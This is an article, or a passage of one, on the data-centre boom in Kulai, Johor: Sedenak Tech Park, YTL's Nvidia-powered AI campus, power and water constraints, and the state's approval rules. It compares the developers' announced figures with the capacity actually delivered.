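# Kulai, Johor: Sedenak Tech Park and the AI data-centre boom

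## How Kulai became a data-centre site, 2019 to 2023

Kulai is a district in the south of Johor, the Malaysian state that faces Singapore across a narrow strait. It covers about 754 square kilometres, a little more than Singapore, and had some 330,000 residents in 2020. Developers have been building data centres there since late 2021, and the first owner of one billed it as the largest campus in South-East Asia. A data centre is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Those in Kulai serve cloud-computing companies and, increasingly, firms that train and run AI models. The two best-known sites are Sedenak Tech Park, an estate owned by Johor's state-owned development company, and the campus where YTL, a Malaysian utilities group, runs Nvidia AI systems.

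Sedenak is a small town near the district's boundary with Pontian. Azhar (2025), in *JLand Group launches Ibrahim Technopolis innovation sandbox*, put the estate 50 km north of central Johor Bahru, the state capital, and 70 km from Singapore. Cole (2025), in *Vantage Set to Buy Yondr Malaysia Data Centre Campus for $1.6B*, put one of the estate's campuses just under 60 km from the Singapore border. Oil palm is the older business here. Bernama reported that Kulim, a plantation company wholly owned by the state's development company, has a palm-oil mill at Sedenak. More plantation land is set for industrial use. According to EdgeProp's *SD Guthrie, Johor state firm to explore development*, the planter SD Guthrie and its state partners plan a 935-acre industrial park in Kulai and are looking at up to 5,000 acres more.

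Three levels of government are involved in any project. Kulai Municipal Council handles local planning and building plans. The Johor state government, led by a chief minister (Menteri Besar), controls land. The federal government sets taxes and, through the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), seeks investors. The Iskandar Regional Development Authority is the planning body for the economic corridor that includes Kulai and much of southern Johor. Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the national utility, supplies electricity.

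### What a data centre needs

A data-centre developer looks for land, electricity, cooling and fibre-optic links. Electricity sets the scale, and the industry gives a building's size in megawatts (MW) before its floor area. The usual measure is IT load, the power drawn by the servers, excluding cooling and other overheads. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power draw divided by its IT load. JTC's *Nxera opens multi-tenanted data centre* describes a new Singapore data centre with a PUE of 1.25, so every 100 MW of servers there needs 125 MW from the grid.

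The distinction matters because press reports tend to describe the deals of two Sedenak developers, K2 and Yondr, as "300 MW". K2 signed for 300 MW of "gross" power, according to w.media's *K2 and TNB Secure Power Deal for K2's Hyperscale Data Center Campus* (2023), while Yondr signed for 300 MW of IT load. At a PUE of 1.25, K2's servers could draw 240 MW, and Yondr's campus would need 375 MW from the grid.

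Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Evaporative cooling removes that heat by evaporating water, which continuously uses up water. Closed-loop cooling carries the heat away in reusable liquid that circulates through sealed pipes. In the "direct-to-chip" version, common in AI buildings, the pipes run right up to the processors. The liquid must still release its heat outdoors, and if the operator uses a cooling tower for this, the site continues to consume water.

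Developers advertise "dark fibre", cable already in the ground that a customer can put into use with its own equipment. Sedenak's main attraction for connectivity is that it is close to Singapore, where the region's submarine cables come ashore. Developers most want to attract hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Alibaba that run cloud computing on a very large scale and may lease a whole building at a time.

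### Singapore stops, then reopens selectively

Singapore had been approving data centres faster than its government thought sustainable. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) reports that Singapore had approved 14 centres with 768 MW of IT capacity on industrial State land in five years, compared with 12 centres with 307 MW in the five years before. The average capacity per centre rose from about 26 MW to 55 MW. In 2019, citing the industry's demand for water and electricity, the government told companies that it would release no more State land for data centres for the time being and would allow no new ones on State land already in use.

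Officials called this a temporary pause, and it lasted about three years. Singapore kept its existing data centres, which by 2021 numbered more than 70 and had a total capacity of about 1,000 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). After its review, the ministry promised to be more selective about new centres. Singapore reopened to them on 20 July 2022, when the telecoms regulator IMDA and the Economic Development Board (EDB) invited developers to compete for a limited amount of new capacity, as announced in IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022). The EDB set three tests: energy efficiency and decarbonisation, value to Singapore as a connectivity hub, and contribution to the wider economy.

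Singapore awarded only 80 MW through the competition in 2023, according to *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (Caillavet, 2025), and did not open a second round, for at least 200 MW, until December 2025. Before the pause, it had been approving about 150 MW a year. A company that wanted a large block of capacity near Singapore in 2021 or 2022 therefore had to look outside the city-state, and its chances of getting that capacity in Singapore were still slim after the reopening.

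Johor was the nearest alternative to Singapore. When Bridge Data Centres broke ground at Sedenak in November 2021, Mingtiandi's *Chindata's Bridge Data Centres Breaks Ground in Malaysia* linked the project to Singapore's moratorium on new data centres. A Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), put the whole state's gain from the moratorium at $35 billion. It is unclear how much of that would have come without the moratorium, since land and power were also cheaper in Johor.

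Johor is often described as cheaper than Singapore, but how much cheaper is less clear. Reuters mentioned lower land costs and affordable power, and Vantage Data Centers (2025), which later bought a campus at Sedenak, cited "competitive land and operating costs", but neither gave a price. According to EdgeProp, Microsoft paid RM447.64 million for 85.37 acres in Johor in November 2023 and agreed to pay RM402.3 million for another 123.14 acres in 2024, or about RM120 and RM75 per square foot. Neither seller was the Sedenak developer, and both deals came after the boom had begun, so they are at best a rough guide to what the first buyers at Sedenak paid for land. Measuring the gap with Singapore would also require a like-for-like price there.

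### From KIDEX to Ibrahim Technopolis

Johor was already preparing Sedenak as a data hub when Singapore's pause brought customers there. The Sun's *Microsoft to set up data centre in Johor*, from about mid-2018, cited unnamed sources who expected Microsoft to build that year in a 303.5-hectare industrial park near Kulai, a project people had talked about since 2014. Jimmy Puah, then the state's investment chief, would not discuss Microsoft but confirmed that the park was to become a data hub. That July he launched a planning document for the area that included a "Sedenak Digital Valley" (Malay Mail, 2018). Tenaga completed a RM68 million main substation at Sedenak in August 2019 (TNB, 2022). It must have started work on the substation well before the pause could have sent anyone to Johor.

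By August 2020 the site was called the Kulai Iskandar Data Exchange, or KIDEX. The Iskandarian's *Kulai Iskandar Data Exchange (Kidex) to Attract RM17.5 Billion Investments* presented it as an alternative data hub for South-East Asia with a dark-fibre link to Singapore. Johor Corporation's *Menteri Besar Johor Visits KIDEX* (2020) forecast RM17 billion of investment and 8,750 jobs. Three days later the Menteri Besar, Hasni Mohammad, gave figures of RM17.5 billion and 1,600 jobs in Bernama's *Kidex to be fully operational in 2023, attract RM17.5 bln investment* (2020). The job forecasts differ by a factor of five, and neither came with an explanation of how it was calculated. Azhar reported RM34.5 billion committed to the park's data centres by December 2025, so the investment forecasts were low if commitments count as investment.

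Johor Corporation, the state's development company, has owned the project throughout. Its subsidiary TPM Technopark developed the estate and sold the early plots. JLand Group, Johor Corporation's real-estate arm, now runs the project.

Sources give different names and sizes for what is largely the same land. KIDEX became Sedenak Tech Park, or STeP, around the start of 2022. Yondr's announcements put the park at 700 acres, while Johor Corporation and Tenaga put it at 745. The figure of 745 is better, because Bernama reported 301 hectares, or about 744 acres; 700 looks like rounding. The park sits inside a much larger tract, which officials called Kulai Industrial Park in 2020, Sedenak Technology Valley in 2022 and, more recently, Ibrahim Technopolis. The tract's area was given as 2,950 hectares under the first name and 7,290 acres under the other two, which is the same size. JLand formally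 launched the tract under its current name in December 2025, with plans for factories, medical technology, logistics and housing as well as data centres (JLand Group, 2025).

The park now has two parts. STeP East is the original estate, where the first campuses stand. STeP West is an extension with 21 more data-centre plots, according to StarProperty's *JLand Group's regional strategy solidifies its role in SEA*. YTL agreed in August 2026 to take about 145 acres of STeP West.

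### Tax breaks and official help

Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* describes two federal schemes that were open to early investors. Malaysia Digital status, which MDEC administers, carries tax and other incentives. The Digital Ecosystem Acceleration Scheme (DESAC) offers tax allowances and reduced tax rates. Investors can now also use the special tax rates of the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone, but Malaysia and Singapore only agreed on the zone in January 2025, too late to have attracted the first buyers.

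Bridge, then a subsidiary of the Chinese operator Chindata, held Malaysia Digital status and also got help with land and utilities. It bought about 40 acres, began building in November 2021 and opened the first of three buildings on 20 October 2022, after 314 days, with TikTok's owner ByteDance as anchor tenant. At the opening, MIDA's chief executive recalled chairing several meetings to sort out the project's electricity, land and water, according to the agency's *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022). Tenaga began upgrading the Sedenak substation for Bridge in April 2022 and finished months ahead of a March 2023 deadline.

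It is difficult to judge from outside whether tax or speed mattered more. In Digital News Asia's *Yondr Group enters Malaysia with 200MW hyperscale data center project* (2022), Yondr's executives attributed their choice of Johor to land, power and nearness to Singapore, and did not mention tax. But companies rarely advertise their tax breaks, so this is weak evidence that tax mattered less.

### The Yondr campus

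Yondr Group, which builds data centres for hyperscalers, announced its entry into Malaysia in March 2022. According to *Yondr Group announces entry into Malaysian market* (Chung, 2022), the company had acquired 72.8 acres from TPM Technopark and planned to build 200 MW of capacity in phases, the first due in 2024.

Besides the plot, Yondr needed an electricity supply agreement with Tenaga and a related indemnity, building contracts for the data centres and a private substation, a maintenance contract for the substation, and construction approvals, according to its lawyers, Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025). The lawyers also had to align the construction contract with the colocation agreement, under which a customer takes space in the building. This was sensible because a developer that promises a customer a date needs a builder bound to the same date.

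The August 2023 electricity supply agreement covered more than 300 MW of IT load through a 275-kilovolt substation. This was 50% more than Yondr had announced for the campus, and the company raised its stated plan to match. The plot stayed the same size, so planned density rose from about 2.7 MW per acre to 4.1.

In March 2024, Yondr energised the substation at its Johor site. Several outlets mistook this for an opening, and Data Center Dynamics' *Yondr powers up data center in Johor, Malaysia* called it a launch. Yondr's construction chief, in AseanTechSec's *Yondr Group powers up data center in Malaysia*, described it as a step towards an operational site. Two months later IFC (2024), the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, announced a loan of up to $150 million to help build the first phase, and in December a consortium of lenders followed with a green loan of more than $900 million.

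The campus had no space ready for servers until June 2025, when Yondr handed over 25 MW, the first part of a 98 MW building. Yondr presented this as six months ahead of schedule, according to *Yondr delivers Johor AI data centre phase six months early* (Mitchell, 2025). It may well have been ahead of the schedule agreed with the client, which Cole's industry sources identified as Oracle, but it was later than the date announced in 2022. w.media's *Vantage Data Centers completes purchase of Yondr's 300MW data center in Johor* (2025) reported that Vantage completed its purchase of the campus in November 2025. Vantage still plans more than 300 MW there, in three buildings.

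### Land sold, capacity announced, capacity running

The gap between what Yondr planned and what it delivered was wide but not unusual. Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore-based operator, agreed to buy 31 acres in the park in May 2023 and promised a first phase of 60 MW by the second quarter of 2024 (Princeton Digital Group, 2023). The company did not break ground until October 2023, and its first phase came to 52 MW (Data Center Dynamics, *PDG delivers first phase of Johor data center campus in Malaysia*).

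| Campus in Sedenak Tech Park | Land | Announced by end of 2023 | First capacity delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 38 acres | 110 MW | First of three buildings, October 2022 |
| Princeton Digital | 31 acres | 150 MW | 52 MW, 2024 |
| Yondr (now Vantage) | 72.8 acres | 300 MW | 25 MW, June 2025 |

These three buyers took about 142 acres, roughly a fifth of the original park. With K2, whose interim power supply was due only in early 2024, the announced total comes to 860 MW. This is consistent with the "in excess of 800MW" that Invest Johor, the state's investment agency, advertised in *How a strategy overhaul is unlocking the hidden value*. Of the four companies, only Bridge had anything open by the end of 2023. Even if it had finished all three of its buildings by then, which is a generous assumption, at most 110 MW of the 860 MW was running.

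The announced total also exceeded what the park's grid connection could carry. If the figures for Bridge, Princeton Digital and Yondr are all IT load, the four campuses would need about 1,000 MW when full, at a PUE of 1.25. The park's director, Faizal Hussin, told reporters that the existing substation can deliver up to 800 MW (Malay Mail, *JLand secures RM30b FDI for StepEast data centre in Johor*, 2025). A larger, 500-kilovolt substation was due by the end of 2026, but Faizal said it would supply STeP West.

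## Nvidia systems, tenants and investors, 2023 to 2026

YTL's campus, the YTL Green Data Center Park, is also in Kulai but is separate from Sedenak Tech Park. It belongs to YTL Power International, the YTL group's utilities company. YTL Power entered the data-centre business in December 2021, when it bought half of a company with a 12.5 MW facility in Singapore, and announced a 500 MW campus in Johor in April 2022, according to The Star's *YTL Power’s DC business to boost earnings growth* (2025). The campus covers about 1,640 acres, more than twice the area of Sedenak Tech Park. About 15% of that land is for data centres and the rest is for renewable energy, according to New Straits Times' *CGS keeps ‘add’ call on YTL Power on data centre-driven earnings outlook* (2026).

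### From H100 chips to GB200 racks

On 8 December 2023 YTL Power announced that it would build AI infrastructure at the campus with Nvidia, the US company that dominates the AI chip market. It planned to install Nvidia's H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most used to train and run AI models) and have a first phase running by mid-2024, according to YTL Power's *YTL to Advance AI Development in Malaysia in Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2023). YTL Communications, a mobile-network operator, would own and manage the AI equipment. YTL Power held 60% of that company, according to MIDA's *YTL Power confirms AI data centre deal with Nvidia* (2023). Nvidia would supply chips and software, including NeMo, a toolkit for building and customising language models. The announcement mentioned no investment by Nvidia, so the partnership looks much like a large purchase of Nvidia's products.

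Three months later, on 18 March 2024, YTL Power announced that it would instead use the GB200 NVL72, a system built around Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (YTL Power, 2024). It had also formed YTL AI Cloud, a business that would rent out computing power and run the machines as part of DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud platform for AI. *NVIDIA Partners With YTL For DGX Cloud Location In Johor* (Chee, 2025) described YTL as one of five DGX Cloud partners worldwide. The chips belong to the YTL group, not Nvidia, though it is unclear whether YTL Communications or YTL AI Cloud now owns them.

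The change of chips probably made the project miss its mid-2024 date. The Star's *YTL Power's fate hinges on data centre growth* (December 2024) also cited tight GPU supply and regulatory developments as obstacles. YTL commissioned the facility in October 2025 and announced its completion on the 31st, after YTL Power's managing director, Yeoh Seok Hong, met Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in South Korea.

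The facility was also much smaller than planned. Late in 2024, YTL still expected to have a 100 MW AI data centre by the second quarter of 2025, though it had not finalised buyers for 80 MW of it, according to The Star's *YTL Power's data centre set to pay off handsomely* (2024). It instead completed a 20 MW facility inside JDC2, the second building on the campus. By June 2026, only 7.5 MW of the 298 MW that YTL had contracted was Nvidia-partnered AI infrastructure, according to Teh's *YTL Data Centre* (2026), a note written for Kenanga Investment Bank after a site visit. Perhaps the hall can support 20 MW and the systems installed so far need only 7.5 MW, but that is a guess.

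Kenanga's profit forecasts also fell. In December 2024 it forecast a net profit of RM987.9 million from the AI data centre in the 2027 financial year, assuming all 100 MW was running. By April 2026 it expected YTL's entire data-centre business to earn RM327 million before tax in 2028, according to The Star's *YTL Power positioned for structural uplift ahead* (2026).

### How many GPUs 100 MW could run

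Supermicro (2024), a server maker, describes the NVL72 as a liquid-cooled cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. Fast links join the GPUs so that software can treat the rack as one very large processor. Nvidia rates a rack at 1.4 exaflops of AI performance, or 1.4 billion billion calculations a second.

A site that takes 100 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.25 has 80 MW left for its servers. If each rack draws 120 kW at full load, a round figure assumed here for illustration, that would run 666 racks, or about 48,000 GPUs. If the 100 MW is IT load, it would run 833 racks, or about 60,000 GPUs. Both are upper limits, because storage and network equipment also need power. At 140 kW per rack, the 48,000 GPUs would fall to about 41,000.

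The same assumption gives a rough check on YTL's supercomputer. In March 2024, YTL planned for more than 300 exaflops, according to BusinessToday's *YTL data centre among world’s first to adopt Nvidia Blackwell* (2024). That would take about 214 racks, with about 15,400 GPUs and an IT load of 26 MW. A 20 MW hall could support about 166 racks, but 7.5 MW would support only 62, with about 4,500 GPUs and 87 exaflops, less than a third of the original plan.

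### Conflicting figures for size and cost

Descriptions of the campus give its size as either 500 MW or 600 MW. YTL announced 500 MW of data-centre capacity in 2022 and planned a solar plant of the same size alongside it. The 600 MW figure was originally the backup supply YTL wanted from the national grid. The two figures would be consistent if 500 MW were the IT load and 600 MW the total draw, which implies a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. By late 2025, however, YTL was calling the whole campus a 600 MW park, and in 2026 it doubled that target to 1,200 MW.

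The cost figures differ because they measure different things. Yeoh said in October 2025 that YTL Power had invested RM10 billion in its AI programme, half in data-centre infrastructure and half in "AI solutions", according to w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025). A month earlier, Johor's Menteri Besar, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, had valued the YTL–Nvidia partnership at RM20.6 billion. His figure is probably a plan for the whole campus, since it is close to the RM22 billion that the brokerage CGS International expected YTL Power to invest in data centres over three to five years, as New Straits Times (2024) reported. Teh put spending on the contracted data-centre projects at RM8.2 billion by June 2026, which is the better guide to what YTL had spent on the campus itself.

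### ILMU and "sovereign AI"

YTL AI Cloud rents out computing power from the Kulai campus and is meant to host AI services for the government and the public. It also runs ILMU, YTL's large language model, named after the Malay word for knowledge. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia completes first Nvidia-powered data centre in Johor* called ILMU the country's first large language model and said it ran on the GB200 systems. Yeoh said about 200 local start-ups were working with YTL to connect their products to its AI. According to YTL AI Cloud, YTL's researchers had released MalayMMLU, a Malay-language test for such models, in September 2024.

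Yeoh promised a "sovereign LLM" in 2023, and Anwar has described sovereign AI as a step towards digital sovereignty. The case for calling the model sovereign is that a Malaysian company owns it and runs it in Malaysia, where Malaysian law applies to the data. A government department that uses ILMU does not have to send its documents abroad.

"Sovereign" is a fair description of where YTL's ILMU model and its data are, but not of the equipment they depend on. The chips are American, YTL planned to build the model with Nvidia's software, and an unnamed US customer has contracted part of the 20 MW facility. The US government cannot easily disable chips that are already in Kulai, but it can withhold replacements. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required a licence to export certain advanced chips to Malaysia. Recipients or users headquartered in the US are exempt, subject to reporting conditions,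 according to Awani's *Kawalan perdagangan AS tidak jejas pusat data Johor* (2026). An American tenant in Kulai may therefore find it easier to get new chips than YTL would for ILMU.

### Solar panels and a constant load

In 2023 YTL said an "equivalent amount of on-site solar energy" would power its 500 MW campus. Power Line reported that the campus would run entirely on solar. But 500 MW of panels cannot meet that demand, because they reach their rated output only in strong sun and the servers also run at night.

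A constant 500 MW load uses 4.38 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The panels would produce only half of that even if they ran at full power for twelve hours every day. If they averaged a more realistic 17% of their rated output over the year, they would generate about 0.74 TWh, a sixth of the requirement before cooling is included. Matching the load over a year would take about 2,900 MW of panels. At the density Power Line gave, 500 MW on 1,650 acres, those panels would cover nearly six times the area of the campus.

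The solar plant was also not ready when the AI facility opened. Choy (2025) wrote in *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* that the campus "runs on renewable energy from a 500MW solar plant". Eight months later, Teh found that a YTL subsidiary, SIPP Power, was still building the first 215 MW, due by the end of 2026. That plant has no batteries, so it will supply nothing after dark. On the same 17% assumption, it would average about 37 MW, well short of the 188 MW of data-centre capacity then in operation. Yeoh himself said only that the campus was powered "partly" by solar, according to Sarawak Tribune's *YTL Power’s green data centre near full capacity*.

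### Grid power and gas turbines

Most of the campus's electricity must therefore come from the grid, and YTL has not yet secured all it needs. Yeoh spoke in 2025 of 600 MW of backup from the grid. Teh reported that, as of June 2026, YTL had signed one 300 MW supply agreement with Tenaga and a second of the same size was pending. If the 298 MW of capacity already contracted is IT load, it would require about 370 MW at a PUE of 1.25, which is more than the first agreement provides.

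That month MBSB Research, which covers YTL Power's shares, said that getting extra electricity was one of the main challenges to the company's 2,400 MW expansion target (Ahmad Tarmizi, *YTL Power berdepan cabaran bekalan elektrik bagi perluasan pusat data*, 2026). Half of that target is for Kulai, and most of the rest is for the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur. The warning applies to Kulai too, because MBSB also said that doubling the campus there to 1,200 MW would require more power from Tenaga (The Star, *YTL Power stamping its mark on DC sector*, 2026).

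In September 2026 YTL Power and Ganda Power reserved four more large gas turbines from Siemens Energy, according to The Star's *YTL Power and Ganda Power secure four additional Siemens Energy gas turbine* (2026). These are probably not for Kulai. Focus Malaysia's *YTL Power ramps up to 1,000MW on strong data centre demand* (2026) reports that MBSB thought the three turbines YTL already had could help it compete in a national tender for new gas plants. The Energy Commission (2026), which is running the tender, wants those plants to start between 2029 and 2031. Any help for Kulai would come indirectly, through the grid, and later than the date by which YTL hopes to have filled its first 600 MW.

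### Who uses the YTL campus

Most of the campus is ordinary colocation, where tenants install their own servers. MBSB counted four or five customers, most of them global hyperscalers. One, a US hyperscaler, is taking 40 MW in three stages between September 2025 and September 2027. YTL has not named its main tenants. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips at the campus for Alibaba. YTL called reports linking it to the transfer of chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026).

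Construction has sped up. The campus had one working data centre in December 2024 and four by June 2026. Working capacity rose from 110 MW in February 2026 to 188 MW in June by Teh's count. CGS estimated that YTL had handed over about 70% of the contracted 298 MW, which implies about 209 MW. Management told Teh to expect about 600 MW by the end of 2027, which would mean adding more than 400 MW in 18 months, but in April the company had told investors to expect 100 MW every 15 months. Teh warned that YTL was starting buildings before it had customers for them, and left the extra 300 MW out of the bank's valuation.

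YTL has started planning a second Kulai campus at Sedenak Tech Park, where it agreed to take land in August 2026. The site covers an initial 145 acres, with an option on another 400, according to YTL Power (2026). MBSB estimated the new campus's capacity at 1,300 to 1,500 MW, according to w.media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner to build up to 1.5GW data* (2026). That would bring YTL's plans in the district to as much as 2,700 MW. In November, Ahmad Tarmizi's *YTL Power berpotensi bangunkan pusat data 4GW* (2026), about a joint venture between YTL Power, SD Guthrie and Bumi Assets, gave a larger figure of 4,000 MW, but this is a possible total for the company, not for Kulai.

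### Foreign investors and tenants

| Origin | Company | Role | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Princeton Digital | Owner and operator | Sedenak, Kulai |
| US | Vantage | Owner of the former Yondr campus | Sedenak, Kulai |
| US | Oracle | Reported customer at the former Yondr campus | Sedenak, Kulai |
| US | Bain Capital | Backer of Bridge | Sedenak, Kulai |
| US | Unnamed hyperscaler and AI customer | Tenants of YTL | YTL campus, Kulai |
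| US | Microsoft, Amazon | Investors; Microsoft has bought land | Johor, district unconfirmed |
| China | ByteDance | Anchor tenant of Bridge | Sedenak, Kulai |
| China | Alibaba, Tencent, ZDATA | Investors or operators | Johor, district unconfirmed |
| Japan | NTT | Data-centre developer | Johor, district unconfirmed |

Alibaba's cloud business opened two data centres in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). They count towards the state's total, but not necessarily Kulai's.

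The projects are hard to sort by nationality. Bridge, once Chinese-owned, now has an American private-equity backer and a Chinese anchor tenant. YTL's campus is Malaysian-owned, but most of its demand is foreign. The *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) from AMRO, a regional economic research office, attributed part of Malaysia's appeal to its position as a neutral destination while the US and Chinese technology industries separate.

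### Approved, spent and planned

Investment totals can mix approved investment, which is the amount companies say they will spend at the time officials clear their projects, with realised investment, which is the amount they have spent. A company may take years to spend the approved amount, and may never do so.

Reuters, in Gulf Times, did not make that distinction when it gave the figure of US$35 billion for Johor. Construction costs suggest that much of the money has not yet been spent. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs*, cited estimates by the research firm Arizton that a Malaysian data centre costs $8 million to $10 million per megawatt to build, and that Johor had about 700 MW under construction in November 2025. AMRO put capacity in all of Malaysia at 860 to 1,000 MW at the end of that year. Even if all of that capacity were in Johor,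 and the 700 MW were finished, construction would have cost at most about $17 billion. Servers could account for some of the gap, since the AI chips in a data hall can cost more than the building.

The RM34.5 billion committed at Sedenak Tech Park is about US$8.2 billion at the exchange rate w.media used for YTL's spending. That is a little under a quarter of the state's US$35 billion.

Capacity plans are further ahead of construction than investment is. Arizton counted about 4,000 MW of upcoming capacity in Johor in November 2025, of which 3,300 MW was only planned or announced. Another figure for the state, 7,000 MW, may include newer or less certain projects, or measure total power instead of IT load. Nationally, Tenaga had signed supply agreements for 8,300 MW by mid-2026, but data centres were drawing 1,054 MW in March, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s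 utility demand*. That was more than double the load a year earlier, but about an eighth of what Tenaga had agreed to supply.

### Jobs and local business

Onn Hafiz credited the YTL–Nvidia partnership with creating thousands of technology jobs. YTL and JLand expect their Sedenak campus to support skilled work in construction, engineering and operations, but gave no number of jobs when they announced the project. The two older forecasts for Sedenak were 8,750 jobs from RM17 billion, or nearly RM2 million of investment per job, and 1,600 jobs from RM17.5 billion, or about RM11 million per job.

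Those ratios support the complaint that data centres bring in a lot of capital but employ few people. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment for the state of Selangor, told Reuters that such projects had historically "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". Selangor now wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Ng was defending his own state's policy and offered no figures for Johor, so his remark is weak evidence about Kulai.

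Johor also gains in ways that Ng's criticism leaves out. Builders and electrical contractors get work, though much of it ends when a campus is complete. YTL's profits go to a Malaysian company in which the Employees Provident Fund, the national retirement fund, holds 12.3%. Land sales at Sedenak bring money directly to the state's development company, but only once for each plot. At the prices per square foot that Microsoft paid elsewhere in Johor, YTL's first 145 acres at Sedenak would be worth roughly RM470 million to RM760 million.

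## Water, electricity and stricter approvals, 2024 to 2026

Johor began to vet data centres more strictly in 2024, when several of Kulai's campuses were still under construction. On 29 April that year, the state formed a coordination committee of 20 agencies. The committee reviews a project's demand for water and power before the developer can seek planning permission, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026).

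### How the committee vets an application

New applications go through five stages, according to The Iskandarian's *Johor Limits Approval of Data Centres*. After an initial screening, a technical committee evaluates the project. The full coordination committee then considers it, followed by the state planning committee. The local council, which in this district is Kulai Municipal Council, gives final approval.

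The coordination committee looks at six things:

- water and electricity use
- environmental impact
- how efficiently the site uses water and power
- access to fibre-optic cable
- cooling technology that saves water
- alternative sources of water

Johor limits data centres to a maximum PUE of 1.4 and a maximum water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.8, according to The Star's *Data centres in Johor explore alternative water sources* (2025). WUE is the number of litres a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its servers consume. Servers drawing a constant 100 MW consume 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so a centre at the limit could use 4.32 million litres a day (MLD). That is slightly more than the 4.16 MLD that experts estimated for cooling a 100 MW centre, as reported in W.Media's *Stressing over Johor's 'water stress'* (2025). The WUE limit therefore allows ordinary evaporative cooling and excludes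 only more wasteful designs.

The state also confines new data centres to designated industrial zones, to keep them away from housing and shops. Sedenak is already an industrial estate, so the rule is little obstacle there and may steer more projects to it.

At the end of 2024 Johor counted 42 data-centre projects: 13 operating, 15 under construction and 14 approved. By November 2025 it counted 51: 17 operating, 11 under construction and 23 approved. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, described those 23 as approved that year, which seems inconsistent with a total that had risen by only nine.

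These counts cover the whole state and include only successful applications, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. Charles Santiago, then head of the federal water regulator, said in February 2025 that 72 data centres in Johor had asked for water, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Data centres in Johor buying own water, says govt* (2025). That is 30 more than the state had approved, which hints that some were refused, but some of the 30 may have been waiting for a decision or may have dropped out.

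### The halt on "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" centres

In November 2025 Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, the state housing and local government chief who chairs the coordination committee, announced that Johor would stop approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres. He said they could use as much as 50 million litres of water a day, about 200 times more than Tier 3 and Tier 4 centres, which typically used 200,000 litres.

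The industry's usual tiers grade how well a data centre keeps running during maintenance and equipment failures. According to Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*, operators must shut down an entire Tier I or Tier II site for maintenance, while at Tier III they can take any component out of service in turn. The tiers don't take water into account, so a Tier IV centre can use evaporative cooling and a Tier I centre can use air cooling.

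Johor seems to use "tier" in a different sense. In August 2025 the state announced that it had adopted "Tier 4 data centre technology", meaning air cooling combined with wastewater recycling (Bernama, *Johor First State To Adopt Tier 4 Data Centre Technology*, 2025). If the halt used "tier" in the same way, it was a ban on designs that consume a lot of drinking-quality water. W.Media instead explained that most centres with evaporative cooling are Tier 1 or Tier 2 in the ordinary sense. This is doubtful, because the hyperscalers that Johor's developers want as customers are unlikely to accept a building that must close for repairs.

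Mohd Jafni's figures are weak on either reading. 50 MLD is 250 times 200,000 litres, not 200 times. At 4.16 MLD per 100 MW, 50 MLD would cool about 1,200 MW, which is YTL's target for its entire first campus in Kulai, while 200,000 litres would cool less than 5 MW. The comparison may therefore reflect the size of the centres more than their design. A 100 MW centre could run on 200,000 litres a day, but only with a WUE of about 0.08, which means evaporating almost no water.

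### Waiting for water until 2027

Johor had already delayed water for some projects that month. Lee Ting Han, the state's investment chief, told investors in Kuala Lumpur that the state could not provide water for cooling before 2027, according to AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*. They could still build with air cooling or another alternative. W.Media understood the delay to apply only to centres that used municipal water for evaporative cooling around the clock.

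Lee blamed distribution, saying "It's not the sufficiency, it's the management". Johor's water is mostly in the centre and east of the state, while demand is in the south, near Singapore. Projects to carry water south were due for completion by mid-2027.

Vivian Wong, an analyst at the research firm DC Byte, wrote in November 2025 that Sedenak Tech Park was telling potential tenants to wait until the last quarter of 2026 for water and power in its second phase. Air cooling alone would not have solved the problem for those tenants, because they also needed electricity.

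The federal trade ministry, MITI, was more optimistic. It told parliament in February 2026 that water constraints had not postponed any data-centre investment (EdgeProp, *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints*). Both accounts can be true, because a company can keep its investment and change its cooling, or start building in the hope that water will be available by the time the servers are installed.

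Two of the planned treatment plants are in Kulai. Bernama's *Four New Water Treatment Plants In Johor To Meet Data Centre Demands* (2024) reported that the first, at Semangar, would have a capacity of 50 MLD and cost RM70 million. It should be ready in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Loji Air Semangar Johor tambah 50j liter air sehari* (2026). The second, Semangar 3, would add 200 MLD but was still being designed in May 2026, according to W.Media's *How Johor deals with thirsty data centers* (2026).

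Johor needs Semangar 3 to meet the 2,700 MLD of demand it expects in 2030. Its existing plants can produce at most 2,352 MLD. The first Semangar project and a 160 MLD plant for Johor Bahru and Iskandar Puteri would raise this to 2,562 MLD, and a plant at Kayu Ara Pasong would raise it to about 2,650 MLD. Even with all of these plants running at full capacity, the state would be about 50 MLD short.

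### Reclaimed water

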